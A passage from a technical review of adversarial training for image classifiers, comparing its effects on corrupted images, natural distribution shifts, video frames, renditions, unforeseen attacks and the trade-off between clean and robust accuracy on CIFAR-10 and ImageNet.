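Adversarial training lowers accuracy on images with altered contrast by 5 points here but by 15 in the results of Ford and colleagues. The adversarially trained networks score 77% in both papers, so the difference comes from the ordinary networks' scores.

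Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the results are averaged. It raises average accuracy by about four points but worsens another common measure, mean corruption error, which divides the error rate on each corruption by that of a baseline network and averages the ratios. With the ordinary network as the baseline at 100, the adversarially trained network scores 108. It makes about half as many errors as the ordinary network on shot noise, but 2.7 times as many in fog and 2.6 times as many when the brightness changes.

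### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues compared noise and fog by the spatial frequencies they affect. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. The researchers subtracted each original image from its damaged copy and split the difference into waves. Noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has much more high-frequency content than natural images, which consist mostly of low frequencies. Blur mostly removes fine detail. Fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies.

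They then added single waves of a fixed size to CIFAR-10 images and measured the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network had a much lower error rate at high frequencies but a somewhat higher one at the lowest frequencies. When the researchers added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

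Ordinary networks can classify many images from fine detail alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network on ImageNet pictures with the low frequencies removed, which left patterns that people can barely see, and the network still classified about half of the pictures correctly. Adversarial training discourages the use of such patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features would suggest. The network then has to rely more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb.

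Frequency explains the gains on noise better than it explains the losses in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, which should have helped in fog if only frequency mattered. Instead, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the most severe, even though the network had become more resistant to low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, because natural images contain little at those frequencies, but can't do without low ones. Their noise also matched only the strength of each wave in fog, not how the waves combine into a pattern.

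These losses are avoidable. AutoAugment improved accuracy on both noise and fog without reducing clean accuracy, although its designers had tuned it only for clean accuracy.

### A smaller perturbation limit

Much of the early evidence came from networks trained to resist strong attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, instead chose the perturbation limit based on accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, their ordinary network scored 74.6%. Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, while a limit of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. With the smaller limit, accuracy on clean images was 93.3%, down from the ordinary network's 95.1%.

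At a limit of 8/255, Ford and colleagues found a gain of more than four points with a larger network, while Kireev and colleagues found a small loss, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Kireev and colleagues say the smaller limit does better because it reduces clean accuracy less, since a network that makes more mistakes on clean images will usually make more on damaged ones too.

Limiting the Euclidean length of the change worked slightly better, giving 83.4% accuracy on corrupted images. The training limit was 0.1, and Kireev and colleagues found that the corruptions typically change an image by about ten times as much. This is direct evidence that invariance can extend beyond the perturbation set, though not to every kind of change, since accuracy on fog and contrast fell even with the smaller limits.

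For such small changes, adversarial training should act much like a penalty on the input gradient. But when Kireev and colleagues trained a network with a gradient penalty, the improvement on corrupted images was limited. The linear approximation therefore does not explain most of the gain from adversarial training.

They also compared adversarial training with training on random noise. A network trained only on images with noise of one strength did best at about that strength and had higher loss on images with less noise. Adversarial training avoids this because the attacker can choose a change of any size up to the limit. Adding noise to only half the training images also largely solved the problem. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, higher than with adversarial training, but the comparison favours noise training because the test includes noise.

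Kireev and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same corruptions they used for the final results. They got the same results when they chose the settings on separate corruptions, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the gains.

### Corruptions on larger images

Adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, Kireev and colleagues measured 47.5% accuracy under corruption for ordinary training, 47.7% for adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel value, and 48.4% with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. The gains were this small even though they again searched for the best limit.

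They did better with a method that measures changes by their effect inside a network. The idea comes from a measure called LPIPS, which defines the distance between two images as

$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_l \alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ is the weight of that layer. Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the attack change the activations at several layers directly, whether or not any real image would produce them. This raised accuracy to 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the corrupted ImageNet pictures.

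Random augmentation with a consistency penalty helped far more. AugMix mixes several simple image operations, and its full version also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and the altered copies. In the comparison by Kireev and colleagues, AugMix without the penalty scored 52.3% on the corrupted ImageNet pictures, and the penalty raised this to 59.3%. Adding their attack on the activations raised accuracy to 61.1%, though clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.1%. Training for the same output in every context can considerably improve accuracy on new corruptions, but on these images the choice of contexts mattered more than finding the worst case.

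On ImageNet, adversarial training with a larger perturbation limit reduced accuracy on most corruptions. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, after adversarial training with a limit of 4/255. It did worse than the ordinary version on 13 of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, and better only on glass blur and pixelation. In fog it made 18% more errors than AlexNet, an older network that serves as the benchmark's baseline. But the model was already weak on clean images, where its error rate was 46.2%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

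*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, includes a better-trained example. Its adversarially trained ResNet-50, with the same attack limit, scored 62.4% on clean images and 32.4% on corrupted ones, compared with 76.1% and 41.6% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Each kept a little over half of its clean accuracy, so adversarial training lowered overall accuracy without reducing the share lost to corruption.

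The same collection contains more favourable evidence for AdvProp, a method that trains on both clean and attacked images and uses separate normalisation layers for each. It includes eight sizes of EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, each in two versions, one trained with AutoAugment alone and the other with both AutoAugment and AdvProp. At every size, the AdvProp version was more accurate on corrupted images, by 1.7 to 6.2 points, while clean accuracy differed by less than a point. This suggests that adversarial examples can be useful training data on ImageNet, as long as the method preserves accuracy on clean images.

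### Effective robustness on new photographs

Artificial corruptions are convenient because researchers can apply them to any image. Natural shifts, in which the photographs come from a new source, are closer to what a deployed model will face. They also make comparisons harder, because a model that does better on the old photographs usually does better on the new ones too.

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second gets more shifted images right, but it also loses much more accuracy. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they plotted the two scores for 78 ordinary ImageNet models. On a suitable scale the points lie close to a straight line, which gives the expected shifted accuracy $\beta$ for any clean accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is the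 difference between its actual and its expected accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big)$$

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice if its training method lowered accuracy on both standard and shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also use *relative robustness*, which is the model's shifted accuracy minus that of the same network without the robustness method. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

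One of their natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs that three of the same researchers had helped collect by following the original ImageNet procedure. The line fits the ImageNetV2 results almost perfectly, and adversarially trained networks lie close to it.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | −0.8 points |
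| ResNet-50, adversarial, limit 4/255 | 62.4% | 0.5 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, limit 8/255 | 47.9% | 1.4 points |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 62.3% | 0.6 points |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial, with denoising layers | 68.3% | −0.1 points |

An adversarially trained network with 62% clean accuracy is therefore about as accurate on the new photographs as an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy. Its effective robustness is about a point higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's, but its clean accuracy is 14 points lower.

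Among models outside the ordinary group, resistance to PGD attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.04). The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places. This fits Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained models rely more on backgrounds. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were at most about two points, and some models trained on hundreds of millions of images gained nothing.

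### Small changes between video frames

Adversarial training should be most likely to help with natural changes that are small. Taori and colleagues used two video datasets in which neighbouring frames look alike to people. A model succeeded on a chosen frame only if it correctly classified every similar frame nearby, up to 20 of them. The score therefore depends on the worst of many small changes, as it does under an adversarial attack.

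Resistance to PGD attacks predicted effective robustness well on this test, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.70 on the two datasets. The adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 and 3.9 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. The learned invariance did carry over to these natural changes, since the models changed their answers less from frame to frame than their clean accuracy would predict. But they got so many of the original frames wrong that the ordinary network was still more accurate on average.

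### Paintings, cartoons and real blur

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues built it to test recognition when texture changes. Its shift from ImageNet is mainly a diversity shift, since ImageNet's collectors asked for photographs only.

For their adversarially trained ResNet-50, accuracy on ordinary photographs of these classes fell from 92.1% to 74.9%, and accuracy on the renditions fell from 36.1% to 31.4%. The gap between the two tests shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points only because accuracy on photographs fell by more than accuracy on renditions.

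Taori and colleagues got a better result on the same images with an adversarially trained network whose denoising layers smooth its internal features. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. Several other adversarially trained models also did well on renditions and on a separate collection of sketches. An AdvProp model reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any model without extra training data, though it started from a stronger network than most of the others.

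These results are hard to reconcile exactly because the networks differ in size, design and clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 that did worse on renditions had lost 22 points of accuracy on the full ImageNet test and was considerably less accurate than the denoising networks. A reasonable reading is that adversarial training helps with renditions, perhaps by making networks rely less on fine texture, but that a large loss of clean accuracy can cancel the benefit. On the smaller PACS collection, Xin and colleagues found almost no gain.

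Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on these from 41.3% to 28.4%. It also lowered accuracy on artificially blurred images, from about 35% to 26%, so the artificial test correctly predicted a drop on real blur.

The two groups disagree about how well results on artificial corruptions predict results on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found at most weak correlations between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that some methods clearly help with both. They combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through deliberately damaged networks, and raised accuracy from 36.1% to 46.8% on renditions and from 41.3% to 48.3% on real blur. They found little or no benefit from augmentation on other natural shifts, such as shop fronts in a different country. Both groups can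 be right, since a method may help with changes of texture and blur but not with changes of place. The poor results of adversarial training on ImageNet don't mean that all training on artificial changes fails.

### Fine-tuning on a new task

Adversarially trained networks compare more favourably with ordinary ones when both are trained further on the new data. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared the two as starting points for 12 other classification tasks and for detecting and outlining objects. The adversarially trained networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet.

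Transfer learning tests differ from tests of accuracy on shifted data because the model first trains on labelled examples from the new task, so it can correct how it uses its features. In the tests on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-R, it has to classify the new images without changing its weights. Without retraining, the model that relies on grass to recognise cows misclassifies cows on sand with high confidence, but training on labelled photographs could reduce or even reverse the weight it gives the background. Lower accuracy on ImageNet also matters less in transfer learning, because the new training replaces the old decision rule.

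The transfer results therefore suggest that adversarial training produces useful features, but they don't show that an adversarially trained classifier will be more accurate under an unexpected shift when there are no labelled examples of it to retrain on. Taori and colleagues point out that such examples may be hard to collect before deployment.

### Newer and larger models

Later adversarially trained models lose less clean accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model in *OODRobustBench* scores about six points higher on clean images than Mądry and colleagues' network. If lost clean accuracy caused much of the harm in the earlier experiments, the harm should be smaller in newer models, but a fair test would compare them with ordinary networks of the same size and training data.

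CLIP, a vision-language encoder, learns by matching images with their captions, and can then classify images from a written list of labels without further training. Kireev and colleagues note that this kind of training on a very large dataset can already improve robustness to many shifts, including corruptions. Adversarially fine-tuning such an encoder could add to that robustness or destroy part of it. Experiments on classifiers trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 can't settle which effect is larger, because those classifiers had much less robustness to lose.

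### Results by type of shift

The table compares adversarial training with ordinary training when there is no attacker at test time. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy on the shifted images unless otherwise noted.

| Type of shift | Direction | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise, CIFAR-10 | Better | +15 | Yin and colleagues |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | Worse | −17 | Yin and colleagues |
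| All corruptions, CIFAR-10, limit 1/255 | Better | +8.1 | Kireev and colleagues |
| All corruptions, CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Mixed | +4.6 / −0.8 | Ford and colleagues / Kireev and colleagues |
| All corruptions, 100 ImageNet classes, best limit | Slightly better | +0.2 to +0.9 | Kireev and colleagues |
| All corruptions, ImageNet, limit 4/255 | Worse | −9.2 | Taori and colleagues |
| All corruptions, ImageNet, AdvProp | Better | +1.7 to +6.2 | Taori and colleagues |
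| New photographs, ImageNetV2 | Worse, in line with clean accuracy | Effective robustness −0.1 to 1.4 | Taori and colleagues |
| Neighbouring video frames | Worse on average | −8.5 and −0.7 | Taori and colleagues |
| Real blur | Worse | −12.9 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | Mixed | −4.7 / +5.7 | Hendrycks and colleagues / Taori and colleagues |
| New tasks after fine-tuning | Equal or better | Consistent over 12 classification tasks | *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* |

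## Whether robustness to attack survives new data and new attacks

Adversarial training may fail to protect a model when images come from a new source, or when an attacker alters them in a way the developers didn't foresee. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the best-known ranking of adversarially trained image models, doesn't test for either case, because it ranks models on their training distribution and against the same kind of attack as in training. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to these small changes to images as necessary but not sufficient.

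An attacker can always leave an image alone, so an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model also gets the unaltered version right. Robust accuracy is therefore a product:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{survival rate}$$

The survival rate is the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in *OODRobustBench*, it is 76% on the original data and 58% on shifted data. About half of the model's 26-point loss of robust accuracy comes from new mistakes on unattacked images, and half from weaker resistance to attack on images it still classifies correctly.

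### The same attack on images from a new source

Li and colleagues tested 706 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 15 artificial corruptions and eight other image collections, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With the attack unchanged, average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 18 percentage points for models trained with a per-pixel limit and by 20 for models trained with a Euclidean limit. On ImageNet it fell by 27. Some CIFAR-10 shifts did much more damage, with fog lowering robust accuracy by 30 points and loss of contrast by 32. Adversarially trained models also do badly on these two corruptions when there is no attack.

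For most of the shifts, a model's robust accuracy on the original data predicts its robust accuracy on the new data, with a straight line explaining more than 90% of the variation between models ($R^2 > 0.9$). The fit is worse for noise, fog, contrast and artistic renditions, and individual models can fall far below the line. One model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9.

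Li and colleagues note that the most robust models lose the most points of robust accuracy on shifted data, and describe this as diminishing returns. But these models do not lose a larger share of their robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model keeps 63% of it on shifted data, while the lowest-ranked model in their published comparison, which starts at 43.3%, keeps 58%. Between these two models, each extra point on the original data comes with about 0.7 points on the shifted data. The gain can be much smaller for a single shift, such as about 0.1 points for ImageNet pictures in fog.

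Li and colleagues extend the trend lines to a model with perfect robustness on the original data, and predict that robust accuracy would reach at most 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These limits are rough, because no CIFAR-10 model in the comparison exceeded 71% robust accuracy on the original data, and the models that departed from the trend were mostly the better ones.

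High accuracy on shifted data that has not been attacked is weak evidence of resistance to attack. CARD-Deck, which led a ranking of methods for classifying corrupted images, classified 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack but only 0.5% under attack.

### Unseen domains and an unseen hospital

Training on several sources might make robustness carry over better. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several domains at once and tested them on a domain left out of training. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from images attacked with PGD, limited to 2/255. Besides PACS and Terra Incognita, they used OfficeHome (everyday objects in photographs and artwork), VLCS (photographs from four collections) and Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals,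 which the model sorts into those with and without a tumour). The survival rates in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, training domains | Robust accuracy, unseen domain | Survival rate, training domains | Survival rate, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 82% | 75% |
| OfficeHome | 52.3% | 34.0% | 73% | 65% |
| VLCS | 58.8% | 47.1% | 74% | 68% |
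| Terra Incognita | 52.9% | 4.0% | 74% | 14% |
| Camelyon17 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 87% | 67% |

Ordinarily trained networks scored below 1% under attack on every unseen domain. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises, and the survival rates for PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS support this conclusion. On these datasets, robust accuracy falls mostly because the model recognises fewer images even without an attack. Terra Incognita is a clear exception. At a new camera location, the network still classified 27.5% of unattacked images correctly, but an attacker could overturn six out of seven of those correct answers.

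The medical result is less reassuring than it looks. Clean accuracy at the unseen hospital was 91.4%, only four points lower than at the training hospitals, so testing without attacks would have revealed little wrong, but the survival rate fell by 20 points. The task also has only two possible answers, so if tumours appear in half the images, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack, not far below the network's 61.0%.

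In all five cases, TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than the PGD method, both on the training domains and on the unseen one. This agrees with the linear relation that Li and colleagues found.

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested certified robustness, which comes with a proof that no permitted change alters the answer. They used *randomised smoothing*, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

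$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.64. The calculation uses the test image itself, so the guarantee holds wherever the image comes from. A distribution shift can still shrink the radius or make the guaranteed answer wrong.

On the unseen PACS domains, the average certified radius against pixel changes fell by only about 6%. At the unseen hospital, certified robustness fell about four times as much. Visual similarity did not predict these results. Photographs were the furthest of the four PACS domains from the rest by a standard measure of distance between image collections, but certified robustness carried over to them best.

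### Why a new attack is a different test

When only the data change, the attacker still uses the same set of image changes as in training, and a robust model must also keep its output constant over that set around unfamiliar images. A new attack can start from a familiar image and move it in directions that training never covered. A model that handles one of these cases well may not handle the other, as three CIFAR-10 models from Li and colleagues' comparison illustrate. The last column gives an average over six attacks not used in training.

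| Training method | Trained attack, original data | Trained attack, shifted data | New attacks, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |

Hypersphere embedding, a variant of adversarial training, scores within about a point of TRADES in the first two columns but 20 points higher on new attacks. Part of that lead could come from the attacks being worse at finding adversarial examples for this kind of network. Larger models did better on shifted data than their original robustness predicted, but much worse on new attacks.

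Resistance to one attack can even rule out resistance to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for the kind of data Tsipras and colleagues studied, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, while each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. One attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, and another can change any features as long as the sizes of the changes total no more than 2.

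The first attacker can make all the weak features tend toward the wrong sign but can't reverse the strong one. The second can flip the strong feature but can hardly affect the weak ones, whose sum averages 300. After the first attack, a positive example usually has a positive strong feature and weak features that tend to be negative. A negative example looks exactly the same after the second attack. No classifier can tell the two apart, so every classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

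Real images needn't behave like this, but the theorem explains how training harder against one attack could reduce resistance to another.

### Image models against unforeseen attacks

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack at several strengths, then tested every network against every attack. Training on strong elastic attacks, which warp the picture as if it were printed on rubber, generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks and lowered it against all the other types. They also compared training on attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change with training on attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The Euclidean training gave slightly lower accuracy against the per-pixel attacks but higher accuracy against all the other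 types.

In Li and colleagues' larger comparison, robustness to the trained attack predicted robustness to larger changes, and to changes measured by a different norm, fairly well ($R^2 > 0.7$). It also predicted robustness to colour shifts. But for CIFAR-10 models trained with a per-pixel limit, it was almost unrelated to robustness against warping, or against one of the attacks that limit the perceptual difference between images. A developer who picks the model with the highest robust accuracy may gain nothing against these attacks.

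Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a broader test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) and revised it in 2023. Its eight main attacks include wood-grain patterns, snow, coloured polygons and blocky pixels. Each attack generates its pattern from adjustable numbers, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and uses PGD to find the most damaging values. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

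| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over eight attacks | JPEG attack | Average over the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 10.2% |

The robustness gained from adversarial training extends to unforeseen attacks, but accuracy remains very low. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend training with the Euclidean limit as the stronger baseline. In this comparison, its advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, which alters the wave components stored in the JPEG format rather than the pixels. Without that attack, the two kinds of adversarial training perform about equally.

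Other methods can also help. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, averaged 19.2% accuracy over the eight attacks, although an ordinary per-pixel attack with a limit of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined adversarial training with PixMix, which blends training images with intricate pictures such as fractals. The combination raised accuracy under the unforeseen attacks from 37.3% with adversarial training alone to 45.1%, and clean accuracy by two points. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% under those attacks, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

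These averages don't show how a model performs in the worst case, which matters most if an attacker can choose the attack. Dai (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Against the worst attack, every model did worse than random guessing. The test is demanding because it includes the strongest version of every attack.

### Training on several attacks at once

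Tramèr and Boneh tried to remedy this by training on several kinds of attack, either averaging the loss over all of them or using only the most damaging one for each image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel had 71.0% accuracy against those attacks, and a network trained on attacks that limit the sum of changes had 66.2% against its own. When the attacker could choose between the two kinds for each image, the first network's accuracy fell to 16.4%. A network trained on the more damaging attack for each image reached 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% it could have reached by matching the two separate networks, each against its own attack.

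Training a network against two attacks separately does not always protect it against their combination. One network, trained on per-pixel changes and on small rotations and shifts, scored 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one of the two, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both.

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treated each attack as an environment and added the variance penalty from V-REx to the average loss. If $R_e$ is the loss under attack $e$ and $\bar R$ is the average over the attacks, the penalty multiplies the influence of each attack on training by

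$$1+2\beta\,(R_e-\bar R)$$

With losses of 1.0 and 1.5 and $\beta = 1$, the factors are 0.5 and 1.5, so the harder attack counts three times as much as the easier one. If $\beta$ exceeds 2, the easier attack's factor becomes negative, and training raises its loss to bring the two losses closer together. Clean accuracy tends to suffer because clean images are one of the environments, usually the easiest.

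The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. In the third column, an image counts as correct only if the model resists every attack in a set that includes both attacks used in training and new ones. None of the models trained on the colour or warping attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Worst of several attacks | Colour attack | Warping attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per-pixel attack | 80.8% | 16.9% | 50.5% | 12.1% |
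| Average over attacks | 80.0% | 14.2% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
| Average with variance penalty | 76.8% | 23.5% | 63.5% | 31.8% |

Training on several attacks without the penalty produced a worse model than training on one, even against attacks that neither model had seen. With the penalty, the model did much better on the two new kinds of change, but its clean accuracy fell by about three points. This is more encouraging than V-REx's results on shifts without an attacker. One possible reason is that researchers can generate every attack on the same images, so the environments differ only in the attack.

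Li and colleagues later tested a model from this line of work and found no such benefit. Its accuracy over their six new attacks was 26.1%, compared with 27.9% for ordinary adversarial training on the same network design. On shifted data under the original attack, the figures were 26.2% and 30.2%. However, the version they tested builds on a different method, in which the attack picks the most damaging of three kinds of change at every step. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found smaller gains for that version, with accuracy against the worst of several attacks rising from 16.5% to 19.6%. The retest therefore casts doubt on the general approach but doesn't contradict its best result. Li and colleagues still consider the combination promising, and suggest using groups of images instead of attacks as the environments.

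## The cost in clean accuracy and the harm of too much invariance

Training on several attacks lowers clean accuracy, and training on one usually does too. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Adversarial training can also make a model keep its answer when the picture has changed enough to make that answer wrong, a harm that clean accuracy doesn't measure.

### A proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict

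Tsipras and colleagues proved that on some data no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however it learns. Their data have two equally common labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Here $p$ is at least one half. Each weak feature has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, and their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time when $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$.

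An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$ can't reverse the strong feature, but subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak one makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The theorem states that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To prove it, separate the cases in which the strong and weak features point to the same label from those in which they point to different labels. On clean data the weak features come from the right class, so the two disagree only when the strong feature is wrong. Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate when they agree and $B$ its error rate when they disagree. The clean error is

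$$pA+(1-p)B\;\le\;\delta$$

Now consider a positive example under attack whose strong feature is right. It looks exactly like a clean negative example whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it gets the attacked examples right exactly as often as it gets the clean ones wrong, which is at rate $B$. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked examples with a wrong strong feature right at rate $A$. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

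$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B+pA\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where the first inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half.

Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time and the classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The features disagree on 5% of clean examples, and the classifier's total error is 1%, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of those examples. Under attack the features disagree on 95% of examples, and the classifier is right on at most a fifth of those, or 19% of all examples.

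| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the accuracies in the last row. Every further point of clean accuracy has to come from the weak features and lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

More data can't remove this conflict, because the bound holds for every classifier. But the bound requires the strong feature to be wrong some of the time. If $p$ were 1, a classifier could use that feature alone and be right on every example, with or without the attack. So the theorem doesn't apply to photographs if they contain robust features that are always right, and people seem to recognise objects by such features. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks also use fragile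 patterns that people ignore.

### The price on real images

The TRADES objective gives a weight of $1/\lambda$ to agreement between the outputs for clean and attacked images, so raising this weight should increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of the weight, five of which appear below.

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
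|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each further increase gains less robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises robust accuracy by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than two, while going from 2 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5. On handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are easier to classify.

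Larger perturbation limits also reduce clean accuracy more. A CIFAR-10 network that Tsipras and colleagues trained without attacks reached 92.2% clean accuracy. With PGD training, this fell to 89.6% at a limit of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. When they used unaltered images for half of each batch, clean accuracy at 8/255 rose to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. Mixing in clean images seems to exchange robust accuracy for clean accuracy without improving the trade-off between them.

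Clean accuracy can fall sharply for very little gain in robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports results for ReBAT, a training method that balances clean and robust accuracy unusually well. Raising its perturbation limit to 10/255 partway through training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

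### How far apart real classes are

An accurate classifier can't be robust if an attacker can turn an image of one class into an image of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether this is possible in standard datasets. For each training image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

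| Dataset | Attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (broad animal classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

A few duplicates and very noisy images were exceptions. Otherwise, the classes lie at least three times the attack limit apart.

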